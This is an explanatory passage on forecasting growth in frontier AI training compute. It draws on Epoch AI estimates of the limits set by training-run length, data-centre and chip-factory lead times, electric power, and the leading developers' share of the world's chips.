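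In another extrapolation, Epoch AI projects about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first model it estimated to be above that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The projection will be difficult to check because it covers only publicly announced models whose compute can be estimated. Secrecy could therefore make the count fall short even if developers train every projected model.

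### Limits on the length of a training run

A trend line uses only dates and amounts of compute, while a causal forecast also uses other information, usually about a quantity that is growing towards a known limit. The distance to the limit and the rate of growth give a forecast date for reaching it.

Training runs for the largest language models have been getting about 1.4x longer each year, but developers have an economic reason to stop lengthening them. A developer with a fixed release date can get more computing time by starting earlier, but then has to use the chips and algorithms available at that earlier date. At some point, an extra month of training is worth less than another month of progress in chips and algorithms.

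Suppose that each year a dollar spent on chips buys 1.35 times as much computing power and better algorithms make each operation worth 3 times as much. Together they improve by a factor of about 4.05 a year, which is a continuous rate of ln 4.05, or 1.4. A training run of length L that ends on a fixed date then has a value proportional to L·e^(−1.4L), which is largest when L is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months.

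That matches Epoch AI's median estimate, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current rate of lengthening, training runs reach the limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress in AI would lower the limit, so runs would reach it sooner. If algorithms improved by 6x a year, the best length for a run would be under six months, and at 2x it would be about a year.

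When runs stop getting longer, growth will slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. This is a drop from 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year to 0.55, about as large as the slowdown around 2018 and just as hard to see at first. Compute would fall below the old trend by a further 0.15 OOM each year, while individual frontier models typically lie about 0.7 OOM from their trend. An analyst with only the compute data might not be sure of the change until the early 2030s, although run lengths can be used to predict it for 2027.

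### Longer lead times

The second limit is the time it takes to build things. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long an AI developer has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
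| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, the wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. This slows growth because investors are unlikely to commit to a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for one step, see what it earns, and decide on the next, so each delay postpones every later step. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it by about 2.2x a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 allowing for longer waits.

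The estimate is rough. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, far faster than normal, and Epoch AI says the added wait per tenfold increase could be as short as four months. Epoch AI also expected that training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers put more of their compute into training.

So far the spending has sped up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives growth of 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, both faster than the forecast 2.2x. The slowdown may still come, because the facilities opening now are ones developers ordered a year or two ago, but its starting date looks later than it did in 2025.

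Forecasters also get some warning, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Most of the sites that could host the largest training runs of 2028 therefore already exist or are under construction. The largest today is Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

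If the largest training run grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November 2026, which Colossus 2 could complete in three and a half months at 30% utilisation. By January 2028 it would reach about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run that size would take more than nine months on all of Hyperion, which is past the economic limit on run length. To stay on the trend, somebody would have to open a larger site, link several sites together or train with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Developers may well do all of these, but observers can look for each in advance.

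Electric power sets a later and looser limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calculated that data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing for 2030, would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would pass the top of that range in mid-2029, or in early 2030 at 4x a year. Spreading a run over several campuses would raise the limit.

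### The share of the world's compute

The leading developers' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which can continue only as long as they can take a larger share from other users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

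The date depends heavily on how fast supply grows. If the world's total compute grew only 2.5x a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales, the same two companies would reach 80% of it in three years. Competition also shortens the time. If the five developers with the most compute started at 45% of the total and all grew a third faster than the world, they would hold all of it in under three years.

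After that, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calls this a new regime and expects the industry to enter it within the next few years. Sustaining 4x annual growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Spending could be about $1 trillion in 2027, or nearly 1% of the world's output, and three more doublings would take it to nearly 8% by 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

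The limits on run length and share would probably take effect one after the other. Growth in training compute would slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x when runs stop lengthening, then to between 2.5x and 3x when the leading developers' share stops rising, if they keep using the same fraction of their compute for their largest run. Both changes could be gradual, because developers will reach the best run length at different times and a company with 60% of the world's chips will find the next 10% harder to get than the last. A kinked curve fitted in the 2030s might still show a single break around 2028.

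Forecasts based on causes can fail too. Lohn correctly identified the falling return on each additional dollar, but drew the wrong conclusion from it because investors were willing to spend far more than he expected. Run lengths, construction times and shares of a fixed supply are a safer basis for forecasts because they have physical or arithmetic limits. A share, for example, can't exceed 100%, whatever investors believe. But they can be used to predict only when individual factors will reach their limits, and a developer that can't lengthen its runs may still find the money for more chips.
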